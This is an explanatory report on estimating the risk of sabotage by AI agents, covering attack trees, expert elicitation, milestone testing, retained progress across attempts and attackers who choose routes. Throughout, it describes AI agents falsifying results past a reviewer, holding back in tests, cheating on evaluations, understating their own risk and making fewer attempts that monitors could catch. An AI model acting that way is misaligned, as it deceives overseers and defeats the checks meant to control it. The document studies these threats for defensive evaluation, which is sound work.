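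Errors in the probabilities matter less at OR gates than at AND gates. If an analyst overestimates the probability of every route by a factor of 1.5, the estimated chance that at least one succeeds is too high by at most the same factor. The exception is a route the analyst leaves out, which in effect gets a probability of zero.

### Asking experts

Without statistics, analysts usually turn to experts, who tend to misjudge the probability of combined events in particular ways. Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973) offered people bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row from a bag that was 90% red (probability of winning 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48) to betting on one red in a single draw from a bag that was half red (0.50). Most also preferred the single draw to betting on at least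 one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red (0.52).

People tend to overestimate the probability of an AND and underestimate that of an OR. An expert who judges a long route to sabotage as a whole will probably rate its chance of success too high. An expert who judges whether any of many routes could work will probably rate that chance too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. An attack tree avoids both mistakes by calculating the combined probability from estimates for each step, provided the expert estimates each step after the first on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. This is because P(*x* and *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*).

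Roger Cooke's "classical model" tests experts before relying on them. Each expert answers the questions of interest and also test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst already knows. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. On ten test questions, about one of a well-calibrated expert's ranges should miss the truth, and four or more would miss only about 1.3% of the time. Cooke's score combines this accuracy with the narrowness of the ranges, since anyone can be accurate with wide enough ranges. Experts who score badly get little or no weight in the final estimate.

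*Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviewed 33 studies that used the method. The review used some of the test questions to set the experts' weights and the others to check the result. On a measure that combined accuracy with the narrowness of the ranges, weighting experts by their scores beat weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weights did better on accuracy alone. This is decent evidence for the method, though Cooke invented it. The loss of accuracy is a serious drawback for a safety estimate, where a range that is too narrow can do damage.

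Security researchers have used Cooke's method to estimate how often an attacker succeeds at a typical step in an attack graph, running their own code on somebody else's machine. In *Estimates of Success Probabilities of Remote Arbitrary Code Execution Attacks* (2012), Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt asked experts about 24 scenarios with different targets and defences, and the estimated success rates ranged from 15% to 67%. Most of that variation would be lost if an attack tree had a single leaf for "the attacker exploits a flaw" and gave it one probability.

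For an AI agent, the test questions could be about how often a certain model completed a certain task, or how many planted errors a team of reviewers missed. These would be good tests of how well experts estimate what an agent can do or what a reviewer will catch, but much weaker tests of how well the same experts judge an agent's inclination to sabotage. Hardly any questions about that inclination have known answers, so it is hard to test the experts on it directly.

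### SaferAI's estimates for cyberattacks

SaferAI has put numbers on the steps of cyberattacks in which human attackers use AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of such attacks. They considered attack trees but rejected them because a tree would have had to describe one particular network, for which data are scarce, and experts would have had to estimate too many values. Instead, they used the 14 broad tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and treated the tactics that an attack needs as a single AND gate.

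The estimates start from a baseline without useful AI, taken from published statistics and reviewed by a specialist. In the most fully documented scenario, a gang of about ten people extorts money from small and medium-sized companies. Nine of the steps are uncertain, with best guesses of between 50% and 90% for the chance that each succeeds. Multiplying these gives a 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds technically.

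Each best guess has a low and a high value. The product of the nine low values is 0.11% and the product of the nine high values is 43%, almost 400 times as much. If the errors were independent, the high end of the range would be only about 12 times the low end. Most of the spread comes from three steps, each with a high value of 90% and a low value of 20% or 25%. Better data on those three would improve the estimate more than better data on the other six.

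The other factors are no more certain. Murray and colleagues multiply 10 gangs by 200 attempts per gang per year, a success rate of 0.064 and a loss of about $0.8 million per success, which gives roughly $102 million a year. They chose 200 as a compromise between estimates of 150, 350 and 400. To get the 350, they took reports of successful attacks, which suggested about 35 successes per gang per year, and assumed that about one attempt in ten succeeds. But 200 attempts at a 6.4% success rate would produce only about 13 successes, so the final figures don't match the reports they were partly based on.

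A check on the total gives a better result. If all ransomware criminals earned as much per person as the gangs in the model, victims would pay about $600 million a year, and the reported figure for 2024 was $813 million. This is some evidence that the product is of the right order of magnitude, but little evidence for the individual steps, because many combinations of leaf values fit the same total, as with the cash machines.

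To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. Each expert judged ten factors in the same scenario, imagining attackers who had AI at five levels of capability. Each level was defined by the hardest task the AI could solve on a cybersecurity benchmark. For each of these 50 judgements, the expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. After a group discussion, the experts gave a second round of estimates.

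Some of the answers were odd. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline for attackers without AI, and another gave the same value for every level of AI. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 1.

Unlike Cooke's method, this one gave all the experts equal weight. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average, as they should if they realise they might be wrong. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. This check relies on agreement among the experts, so it doesn't measure calibration, and Murray and colleagues point out that all nine might be far from the truth.

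Each scenario requires fifty judgements, which is a lot to ask of busy people, so an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played five different experts to estimate the other eight scenarios. On the scenario that humans also estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together widened the gap, and the humans' estimate of the increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's.

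The experts sometimes had only indirect evidence. Neither of the two benchmarks tests bargaining over a ransom, for example, so the experts had to infer an AI's effect on ransom payments from its success at puzzles that include cryptography. The models also assume that defenders don't react, and that each step either fully succeeds or fails.

A more basic objection is that asking experts for the total damage directly might be more accurate. They can allow for things the formula leaves out, such as more attackers adopting a profitable method. And if experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree with the formula, and the calculation doesn't show this. On the other hand, experts who answer a broad question may each have a different scenario in mind, and their answers wouldn't show which step to defend. Both points seem right, so a sensible analyst would ask both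 kinds of question and investigate any large gap between the answers. Murray and colleagues did not run that comparison. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and offer them mainly so that others can say where they disagree.

Using AI models as experts to estimate these probabilities is particularly worrying for sabotage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that this is circular because the models producing the estimates share their architecture with the models being assessed. This is mainly a source of bias when the attackers are human criminals, but when the attacker is an AI agent, a misaligned model might be estimating its own chances of success and have a reason to understate them.

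### Severity scores and forecasts that can be checked

The large public record of what attackers do with software flaws shows how much a severity score can differ from a forecast of exploitation. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Analysts have used these scores as a starting point for leaf values, but severity isn't probability. There is no reason to think that attackers are twice as likely to exploit a flaw that scores 8 as one that scores 4, and multiplying such scores along a path gives a number with no clear meaning.

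The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. After 30 days, its operators can see whether anybody did. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which runs both EPSS and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), compared the two on 139,473 flaws in October 2023. Attackers exploited 3,852 of those flaws in the following month.

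| Rule for choosing which flaws to fix | Flaws chosen | Chosen flaws that attackers exploited | Share of chosen flaws exploited | Share of exploited flaws chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 4.0% | 82.2% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 65.2% | 63.2% |

The EPSS rule catches somewhat fewer of the exploited flaws but takes less than a twentieth of the work. Results like these also let FIRST improve the system, and it released a fourth version in March 2025. An EPSS probability is the chance that somebody exploits the flaw somewhere, but an attack tree needs the chance that a particular attacker succeeds against a particular machine.

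Sabotage by AI agents has no comparable record. EPSS is trained on thousands of exploited flaws a month, whereas the public record of agents acting against their developers' or users' intent consists of a few incidents, and it is disputed whether some of those were deliberate. Successful sabotage would also be missing from the record, because nobody would have noticed it. The record goes out of date quickly too, since a probability estimated for one model may not hold for its successor a few months later.

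Waiting for more data won't solve this for the most serious harms. If the true risk were one in a thousand per company per year, ten companies would together expect one case in a century. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show that a risk model is valid without outcomes to compare it with, but the purpose of the model is to avoid those outcomes. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study from SaferAI, concludes that first estimates for unprecedented risks such as loss of control must rely heavily on experts. It cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has used expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. But engineers there could test pumps and valves, which don't behave differently when watched, as AI agents may.

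### Comparing attack graphs with real intrusions

Researchers can also check an attack graph with harmless exercises, though the best-known result is discouraging. In *An Empirical Test of the Accuracy of an Attack Graph Analysis Tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) tested the rule-based program MulVAL. They gave it the network layouts of eight fictitious organisations with 199 machines, along with the results of a scan for known flaws. Two teams of attackers then spent two days trying to break in and reported which machines they had compromised.

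The attackers compromised 29% of the machines that MulVAL had classed as impossible to compromise, more than three times the rate for machines it had classed as vulnerable. Sommestad and Sandström mainly blame errors in the scanner's output and the way MulVAL interpreted it, so the graph's logic may have been sound even though the facts it started from were wrong. One exercise with one scanner can't establish how attack graphs perform in general, but it is a good reason not to trust an untested graph.

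Other researchers have compared a model's output with expert opinion instead. *The Cyber Security Modeling Language* (Sommestad, Ekstedt and Holm, 2013) presents a tool that computes the probability that attacks on a company's systems will succeed. In a test, its assessments were about as reasonable and correct as those of a security professional. The tool is therefore useful if the alternative is to hire a professional, but the test doesn't show that either is right about how often attacks succeed.

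More recent work has not closed the gap. In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) present a program that simulates attacks and defences on an attack graph, and use it to train automated attackers and defenders. They based the simulation on data from an emulated network, a working copy built for experiments. But they evaluated the agents only in the simulator and did little to compare its predictions with events on the emulated network, so their results don't show how closely the simulation resembles a real network. They say that such a comparison would be a large project with few precedents.

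Evaluators could adapt the 2015 exercise to AI agents by listing the harms a graph predicts an agent could cause in a test environment, then instructing the agent to cause as many of them as it can and comparing the results with the list. This would test the graph's facts and rules, but not the probability that an agent would attempt any of these harms without being told to.

### Ranking routes and stating a probability

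An analyst can choose which route to block first with much less accurate probabilities than are needed to state the risk. Jackson and colleagues note that two models may give very different estimates of the expected damage but the same answer about which of three safeguards helps most, and they regard such agreement as a good sign. It is a weaker sign if both models take their leaf values from the same source.

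Ranking is easier partly because errors in shared steps cancel out. In the falsified-result example, {*c*, *d*} has a probability of 0.06 and {*a*, *b*, *c*} has 0.04. Both include *c*, the reviewer's oversight, so their order depends only on whether *d* (0.3) is greater than *a* × *b* (0.2). The estimate for *c* could be wrong by any factor without changing the ranking.

Errors in the other steps don't cancel, and a consistent bias distorts the estimates for long routes more than those for short ones. If the analyst's invented values were all too low by a factor of 1.5, the correct probability of {*c*, *d*} would be 0.06 × 1.5² = 0.135, and that of {*a*, *b*, *c*} would be 0.04 × 1.5³ = 0.135. The two routes would be equally likely, and a larger bias would reverse their order. Underestimating every step therefore makes long routes look too safe compared with short ones, so a ranking of routes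 of similar length is more trustworthy than one that mixes short and long routes.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the analyst needs the absolute probability. In the example, the chance of harm is *c* × 0.44, and the result is most sensitive to the reviewer's term, *c*. A 10% error in *c* changes the result by 10%, while the same error changes it by about 5.5% in *d* and about 3.2% in *a* or *b*. Jackson and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis as a partial substitute for checking against outcomes, since it shows which inputs most need to be accurate, though not whether the model is right. They also suggest using cautious, upper-end estimates when comparing a risk with a limit, and say rougher estimates are enough for choosing between safeguards.

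Suppose the company will accept a risk of at most 0.05 per release decision. If *c*, the probability that the reviewer misses a falsification, could be anything from 0.1 to 0.4, the risk is between 0.044 and 0.176, and the company can't tell whether it is within the limit. Taking the other values as given, it only needs to know whether the reviewer misses fewer than about 11% of falsifications, because 0.05 / 0.44 ≈ 0.114. Planting false results and counting how many the reviewer catches would test this far better than another round of expert opinion.

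## What do tests of single steps show about the whole chain?

The company in the example could plant false results to learn how often its reviewer misses them. An evaluator could also test the agent's own steps one at a time and multiply the success rates to estimate the chance of a complete attack. Researchers have found cases where this estimate is far too low and cases where it is far too high. Even an accurate estimate for one attempt can mislead, because a deployed agent may get hundreds of attempts and keep what it gained from the failed ones.

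### The milestone method

Testing steps separately takes far fewer runs when success is rare. If an agent completes each of four stages with probability 0.1, an evaluator who only runs the whole task needs about 10,000 runs to see one success. Starting the agent at the beginning of each stage reduces this to about ten runs per stage, or forty in total, to see one success at every stage.

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this as the milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). A milestone is an intermediate point in a task at which an evaluator can test the agent separately. To test a later stage, the evaluator supplies finished work for the earlier ones, written by a person or taken from one of the agent's own successful runs. The estimate is

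P(whole task) = P(*M*₁) × P(*M*₂ | *M*₁) × … × P(*M*ₙ | *M*ₙ₋₁),

where *M*ᵢ means that the agent has reached milestone *i*. This is the calculation for a single AND gate whose steps happen in a fixed order.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared this product with the success rate of complete runs. They used ten tasks that involved working in a terminal, running code and solving logic and maths problems, and ran each whole task and each milestone 100 times, mostly with GPT-4o. When they counted a complete run as a success only if the agent got every milestone right in the prescribed order, the product was a good estimate, and the measured success rate fell outside the product's 97.5% confidence interval for only one task. When they counted every run with a correct final answer, the rate fell outside the interval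 for seven of the ten tasks, and the product was consistently too low.

The milestone product is not a safe upper limit on risk, because it covers only one way of doing the task and the agent may find others. Højmark and colleagues expect this bias to be larger in realistic work, since they chose tasks whose steps depend heavily on one another, which favours the method. In the falsified-result tree, an evaluator who tests only *a*, *b* and *c* gets 0.04, but the chance that some attack succeeds is 0.088.

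Phuong and colleagues also had a fallback for tasks that the agent could not complete even in stages. A human expert goes through the agent's possible next actions, starting with the most probable, and picks the first useful one. The more help the agent gets, the lower its estimated chance of success. Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimates success even more severely. Each choice at least halves the estimate, even when the expert accepts the agent's first suggestion. After ten choices, the estimate is at most about 1 in 1,000 for an agent that may have needed no help.

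### What a failed attempt erases

The product of the milestone success rates applies to one try at the whole chain. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what single-step tests imply for a campaign of many attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Under full reset, every failure sends it back to the start. Under full retention, it keeps every milestone it has passed and loses only the attempt.

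Let *k* be the number of milestones, *B* the number of attempts, and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ the success probabilities. Under full reset, the agent needs *k* successes in a row. Such a run can begin at any attempt from the first to number *B* − *k* + 1, and each possible run has a probability of at most *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₖ. Adding these up gives

P(full reset) ≤ (*B* − *k* + 1) × *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₖ.

Under full retention, failures may come between the successes, so any *k* of the *B* attempts can be the successful ones. The number of ways to choose them is C(*B*, *k*) = *B*! / (*k*! (*B* − *k*)!), and the bound is

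P(full retention) ≤ C(*B*, *k*) × *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₖ.

Suppose an agent has 20 attempts to complete a chain of four milestones, and each attempt at a milestone succeeds with probability 0.01. Under full reset, the chance of completing the chain is at most 17 × 0.01⁴ = 0.00000017. Under full retention, there are 4,845 ways to place the four successes, so the bound is about 0.00005. The exact value, which is the chance of at least four successes in 20 tries, is about 0.00004. An agent that keeps its progress is therefore about 250 times as likely to finish as an equally able agent that doesn't. The gap widens with more attempts, since going from 20 to 40 roughly doubles the full-reset bound but multiplies the full-retention bound by almost 19.

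Many tasks lie in between, with checkpoints that save progress at only some milestones. If the checkpoints divide the milestones into *s* segments and a failure erases only the progress within the current segment, the multiplier is C(*B* − *k* + *s*, *s*). With one checkpoint after the second of the four milestones, the multiplier is 153, and the bound for 20 attempts is about 0.0000015.

An AI agent's progress might survive a failure as a permission that stays valid, an altered file that nobody restores, or notes the agent can read in its next task. If a developer gives each task a fresh workspace and temporary permissions, the agent comes closer to a full reset after each failure. That could reduce the risk by a large factor even if the agent's success rate on each step stayed the same.

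### How many failures are enough?

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the term "clean sheet" for a record in which an agent fails every milestone test. Phuong and colleagues recorded clean sheets for two Gemini 1.0 models, each of which failed all ten unaided runs at each of a task's four milestones. They reported an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that a single attempt at the whole task would succeed, and made no claim about repeated attempts.

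Forty failures don't show that success is impossible. Suppose an evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the chain. The evaluator then has to consider every set of milestone success probabilities that would produce forty failures at least 2.5% of the time. If the four milestones are equally hard, each with success probability *p*, then (1 − *p*)⁴⁰ ≥ 0.025, so *p* could be as high as 0.088.

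Under full reset, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that this record is good enough for up to 169 attempts, since (169 − 3) × 0.088⁴ is just under 0.01. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises the limit to 185. Under full retention, the same record is good enough for only 10 attempts, an average of two and a half per milestone. If a developer reported "forty failures out of forty" without saying what the agent keeps after a failure, readers could not tell which of these limits applies.

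Their rule also gives the number of tests an evaluator should plan. The table applies it to four milestones with the same 1% target and 97.5% confidence. The counts are totals, divided equally among the milestones, and every test has to end in failure.

| Attempts the result should cover | Failed tests needed, full reset | Failed tests needed, full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 96 |
| 200 | 44 | 1,048 |
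| 2,000 | 80 | 10,532 |

Covering an agent that keeps its progress soon takes many tests, because the number needed grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. The evaluator also has to fix the plan before seeing any results. Changing the number of tests or the passing rule afterward requires a different calculation, and so does certifying an agent that has passed a few milestones.

Some milestones need more tests than others. Suppose a chain has a segment of three milestones, then a checkpoint, then one last milestone, and the agent passes each milestone with probability 0.01. In 1,000 attempts at each segment, the agent would almost certainly pass the last milestone, but its chance of getting through the first three would be only about 0.001. Testing the last milestone would add little, because the low risk comes from the three-milestone segment. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues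 prove that when the target risk is very small and each segment is clearly either easy or hard to pass in the available attempts, the most efficient plan divides nearly all the tests equally among the milestones in the hard segments.

Easy steps can help the defender too. If a failure sends the agent back through a set-up step that always succeeds, each retry uses two attempts instead of one, so the agent gets about half as many tries at the step that can fail. In one example with a budget of 100 attempts, three of the six steps are set-up steps of this kind, and counting them properly reduces the number of tests from 78 to 63.

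### Steps that succeed together

These guarantees hold only if the agent can't skip a milestone, reach the goal by another route or keep progress that it would lose in the model, and if every attempt counts towards the limit. The agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment must also never exceed its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. An agent breaks this last condition if it learns from its failures or finds the real situation easier than the one the evaluator prepared. The tests can't show whether this condition holds.

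Even if the success rate measured for each step is correct on average, multiplying the rates can give the wrong probability for the whole chain. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two milestones, two attempts and a hidden factor that is present with probability *r*. Every attempt in a campaign succeeds if the factor is present and fails if it is absent. An evaluator who tests either milestone in fresh campaigns finds a success rate of *r* and multiplies the two rates to get *r*². But an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second, so the true probability is *r*. For *r* = 0.01, the product is too low by a factor of 100. With four milestones, it would be too low by a factor of a million.

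Sabotage could plausibly involve a hidden factor of this kind, such as a goal that only a certain kind of task brings out and that the agent then pursues at every step. An evaluator could represent this with the attack-graph correction described earlier, which gives dependent steps a common parent, but only if they already suspect the factor.

If we assume nothing about how the steps depend on each other, a whole chain can be as likely as its least likely step. Forty failures in forty runs of each of the four steps would then allow a probability of up to 0.088 that a single attempt completes the chain, compared with 0.088⁴ ≈ 0.00006 if the steps are independent. Nearly all the reassurance from seeing no successes therefore comes from assuming independence. If the testing conditions suppress the behaviour, even 0.088 is too optimistic, because all forty runs fail for the same reason and provide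 little more evidence than one run.

Evaluators can look for a hidden factor by running complete chains as well as single steps. A few full runs can't measure a risk of one in a million, but they can reveal a large dependence between steps. If two steps each succeed 10% of the time and are independent, both should succeed in only about 1% of runs, so a much higher rate would suggest that they are dependent.

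### Steps inside a longer task

Repeated runs of whole tasks give some information about the whole chain. METR, for example, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. The success rate falls as tasks get longer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the shape of this curve can't support the conclusion, drawn by some analysts, that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and that alone can produce the shape even if the failure rate within every task stays constant or rises.

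Suppose an agent completes half of all four-hour tasks. It may have a 50% chance on each one, or it may always complete the same half and always fail the rest. One run per task can't distinguish these cases. With two runs per task, both runs succeed on about 25% of tasks in the first case and 50% in the second. The difference matters for sabotage because retrying after a failure helps the agent only in the first case.

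Under further assumptions, Zhao can use repeated runs to estimate whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task. The most important is the prefix assumption, that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task. Data on final outcomes can contradict this assumption in special cases, such as when agents do better on longer tasks, but data compatible with it cannot show whether it is true. To test it, an evaluator has to record whether the agent is still on track at a fixed checkpoint and compare the results across tasks of different lengths that begin the same way.

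Zhao ran that comparison with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Each problem was a chain of simple calculations, each using the result of the one before. The model tried 100 problems eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the problem continued to step 48, although the first 24 steps were identical. Three more experiments with new problems showed an effect in the same direction. One of them used another model, gpt-oss-20b, and the gap was 31.5 percentage points. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

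A milestone test would have missed this. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct 24th value, the model's error rate was about as low as on the first 24 steps of a short problem. An evaluator who tested the two halves separately and found the first experiment's 87% success rate on each would predict that 76% of full runs succeed (0.87 × 0.87). The results of that experiment imply that at most about 22% did.

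Multiplying milestone success rates can therefore give an estimate that is too high or too low. The estimate leaves out alternative routes, which lowers it, but starting each test from a tidy state may spare the agent difficulties it would meet in a full run, which would raise it. Zhao's tests used two small models on arithmetic problems without tools, so the size of the error may not carry over to capable agents. Evaluators who already run full tasks can still check for the error by recording progress at each milestone and comparing the success rates with those from separate tests.

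### Do agents show their full ability in tests?

A failed test is weak evidence that an agent can't do a task if the agent ran out of resources. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model the institute tested could complete one 20-hour cyberattack exercise with a budget of less than 30 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write). In AISI's set of shorter cybersecurity tasks, models solved around 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. For the most capable current models, raising the budget per task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task they could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14. Failures on a small budget are therefore poor evidence about an agent with a large one, especially for long chains, which are the first to run out of tokens.

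The score also depends on what the evaluator counts as success. METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. It detected such attempts more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Excluding those runs may be right in an ordinary ability test, but in a sabotage test a forbidden shortcut to a milestone is still a way of reaching it, so evaluators should record such runs separately and not simply mark them as failures.

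An agent may also do less than it can, perhaps because it recognises a test or objects to what the work seems to be for. Suppose an agent scored lower on coding tasks presented as safety research than on matched tasks presented as ordinary programming. The lower score would understate its ability, but the gap alone wouldn't show that the agent was hiding something dangerous.

Small reductions in measured success rates compound along a chain. If an agent succeeded at each of four milestones 10% of the time in testing but 16% of the time otherwise, multiplying the test results would underestimate its chance of completing the chain by a factor of 1.6⁴ ≈ 6.6. More tests of the same kind would not correct this, since every run would have the same bias. Evaluators can present the same milestone in several ways and treat a difference in success rates as a warning. Similar rates are less informative,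 because an agent could hold back in every version.

### How far agents now get

Cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks, test whole chains directly. The UK AI Security Institute's range "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the institute's US counterpart, gives the latest step counts. The most capable US models reached 28.5 steps on average. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, averaged 17, and GLM-5.2, an older open model, averaged 11.

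An average step count doesn't determine how often an agent finishes. The most capable models completed the range in six or seven of ten attempts. If the average of 28.5 steps covers those same runs, the unfinished ones stopped at about step 20 to 23 on average, so the runs seem to have either finished or got stuck well before the end. Kimi K3 finished one of its ten attempts, even though its average was barely past the halfway point.

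The number of steps is also a poor measure of difficulty. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range in six of ten attempts, but a 7-step attack on an industrial control system in only three of ten. On average, that is a success rate of about 98% per step on the long chain and 84% on the short one. A sabotage tree with many leaves may therefore describe an easier attack than a tree with few.

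AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a harder range, a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. The two newer models in the title solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra's was 42.6 hours, at $429. Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence of ability, since an agent with a success rate below about 74% would achieve this less than 2.5% of the time.

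AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The agents had also been told to attack, so the results don't show whether they would sabotage anyone on their own initiative.

Even so, they change what evaluators should test. The milestone method made sense when agents almost never completed a long chain, but evaluators can now directly measure how often the strongest agents complete some long chains. The models also found routes through Zero Energy that its designers had not built in, which violates the condition that no alternative route exists. For a technically simple chain, such as falsifying a test result, it would be prudent to assume that a capable agent can carry out its own steps. If the agent in the example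 always misstated the summary (*d* = 1), the chance of harm would rise from 0.088 to 0.2, which is the probability that the reviewer misses the misstatement.

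## Does the calculation hold when the attacker chooses its route and safeguards fail together?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that strengthening one part of a system doesn't change the probability of steps elsewhere. This is roughly true of a pump in a power plant, which fails about as often whether or not engineers have strengthened the valve next to it. But an attacker who finds one route harder can take another, so the probability that an attacker tries a route depends on all the other routes and on what the attacker knows about them.

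In the falsified-result example, suppose the company halves *d*, the probability of a misstated summary, from 0.3 to 0.15. The probability of {*c*, *d*} falls from 0.06 to 0.03. But an agent that picks the route most likely to succeed would switch to {*a*, *b*, *c*}, which still has a probability of 0.04, so its best chance falls by only a third. Lowering *d* to 0.2 would have the same effect, because the two routes would then be equally likely to succeed. When the agent chooses its route, *b* and *d* must be the probabilities that those steps succeed if the agent tries them.

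How much a safeguard helps also depends on how the agent chooses its route. One agent might commit to a route before knowing whether it has write access. Another might check its access and then take the better route. A third might try every route open to it.

| Safeguard | Agent commits in advance | Agent checks its access, then picks one route | Agent tries every open route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.088 |
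| Halve *d* | 0.040 | 0.055 | 0.064 |
| Withdraw write access | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Halve *c* | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.044 |

Halving *d* is better than withdrawing write access against an agent that picks one route, but slightly worse against an agent that tries every route. Halving *c*, the reviewer's miss rate, works best against all three types of agent because every route goes through the reviewer.

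### The dispute over terrorism risk

Terrorism analysts have argued about this problem for years. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security assessed biological threats with event trees, which start from one event and branch into what might follow. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* concluded that event trees alone were not enough, because terrorists are intelligent adversaries who make decisions.

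Ezell and colleagues defended the trees in 2010. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, quote their central claim, that all probabilities depend on the analyst's current knowledge and that terrorism is no different in this respect from natural hazards or machines. On this view, an analyst who learns something about a terrorist group's plans just revises the probability. The approach multiplies three numbers:

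risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences.

This has practical advantages, because a government has to divide a budget among many threats and its intelligence services collect evidence about what terrorists intend and can do.

Brown and Cox reply that an attacker may react to the estimate itself. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker avoids the top two as too well defended and the bottom two as too unlikely to work. The two attacks ranked highest then have a probability of zero. Another attacker might trust the experts and choose whatever they rank first. Any ranking would then correctly predict the attack, even one from a random number generator.

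Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can also do research. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker can carry out only one attack and wants it to succeed. The expected deaths depend on what the attacker can find out first:

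| Defence | Attacker learns nothing new | Attacker learns whether B would work | Attacker learns whether each would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy protection against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light protection against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

An analyst who looks only at the original probabilities predicts attack B and protects heavily against it. That is the right choice if the attacker learns nothing new, but the wrong one if the attacker can find out that B would fail and switch to A. (The last column assumes that the attacker picks A if both would work.)

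Brown and Cox recommend a robust decision, which means listing the probabilities the attacker might plausibly act on and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across them. Here that defence is light protection against both, with at most 144,000 expected deaths. If the attacker turns out to have learned nothing, this caution adds 60,000 expected deaths.

They calculate that an attacker who can research both options attacks only 72% of the time but succeeds in every attack, while an attacker without research always attacks and succeeds 60% of the time. Research therefore raises the overall success rate from 60% to 72%, which undercuts their suggestion that better-informed attackers may be less of a threat because they give up on attacks that would fail. This is a reason to worry about tools that let an AI agent check its chances before acting. An agent with such tools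 would make fewer failed attempts, which are the ones a monitor has the best chance of catching in time.

Past data can also point to the wrong safeguard. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, the defender sees only the bottom row of this table:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
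| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

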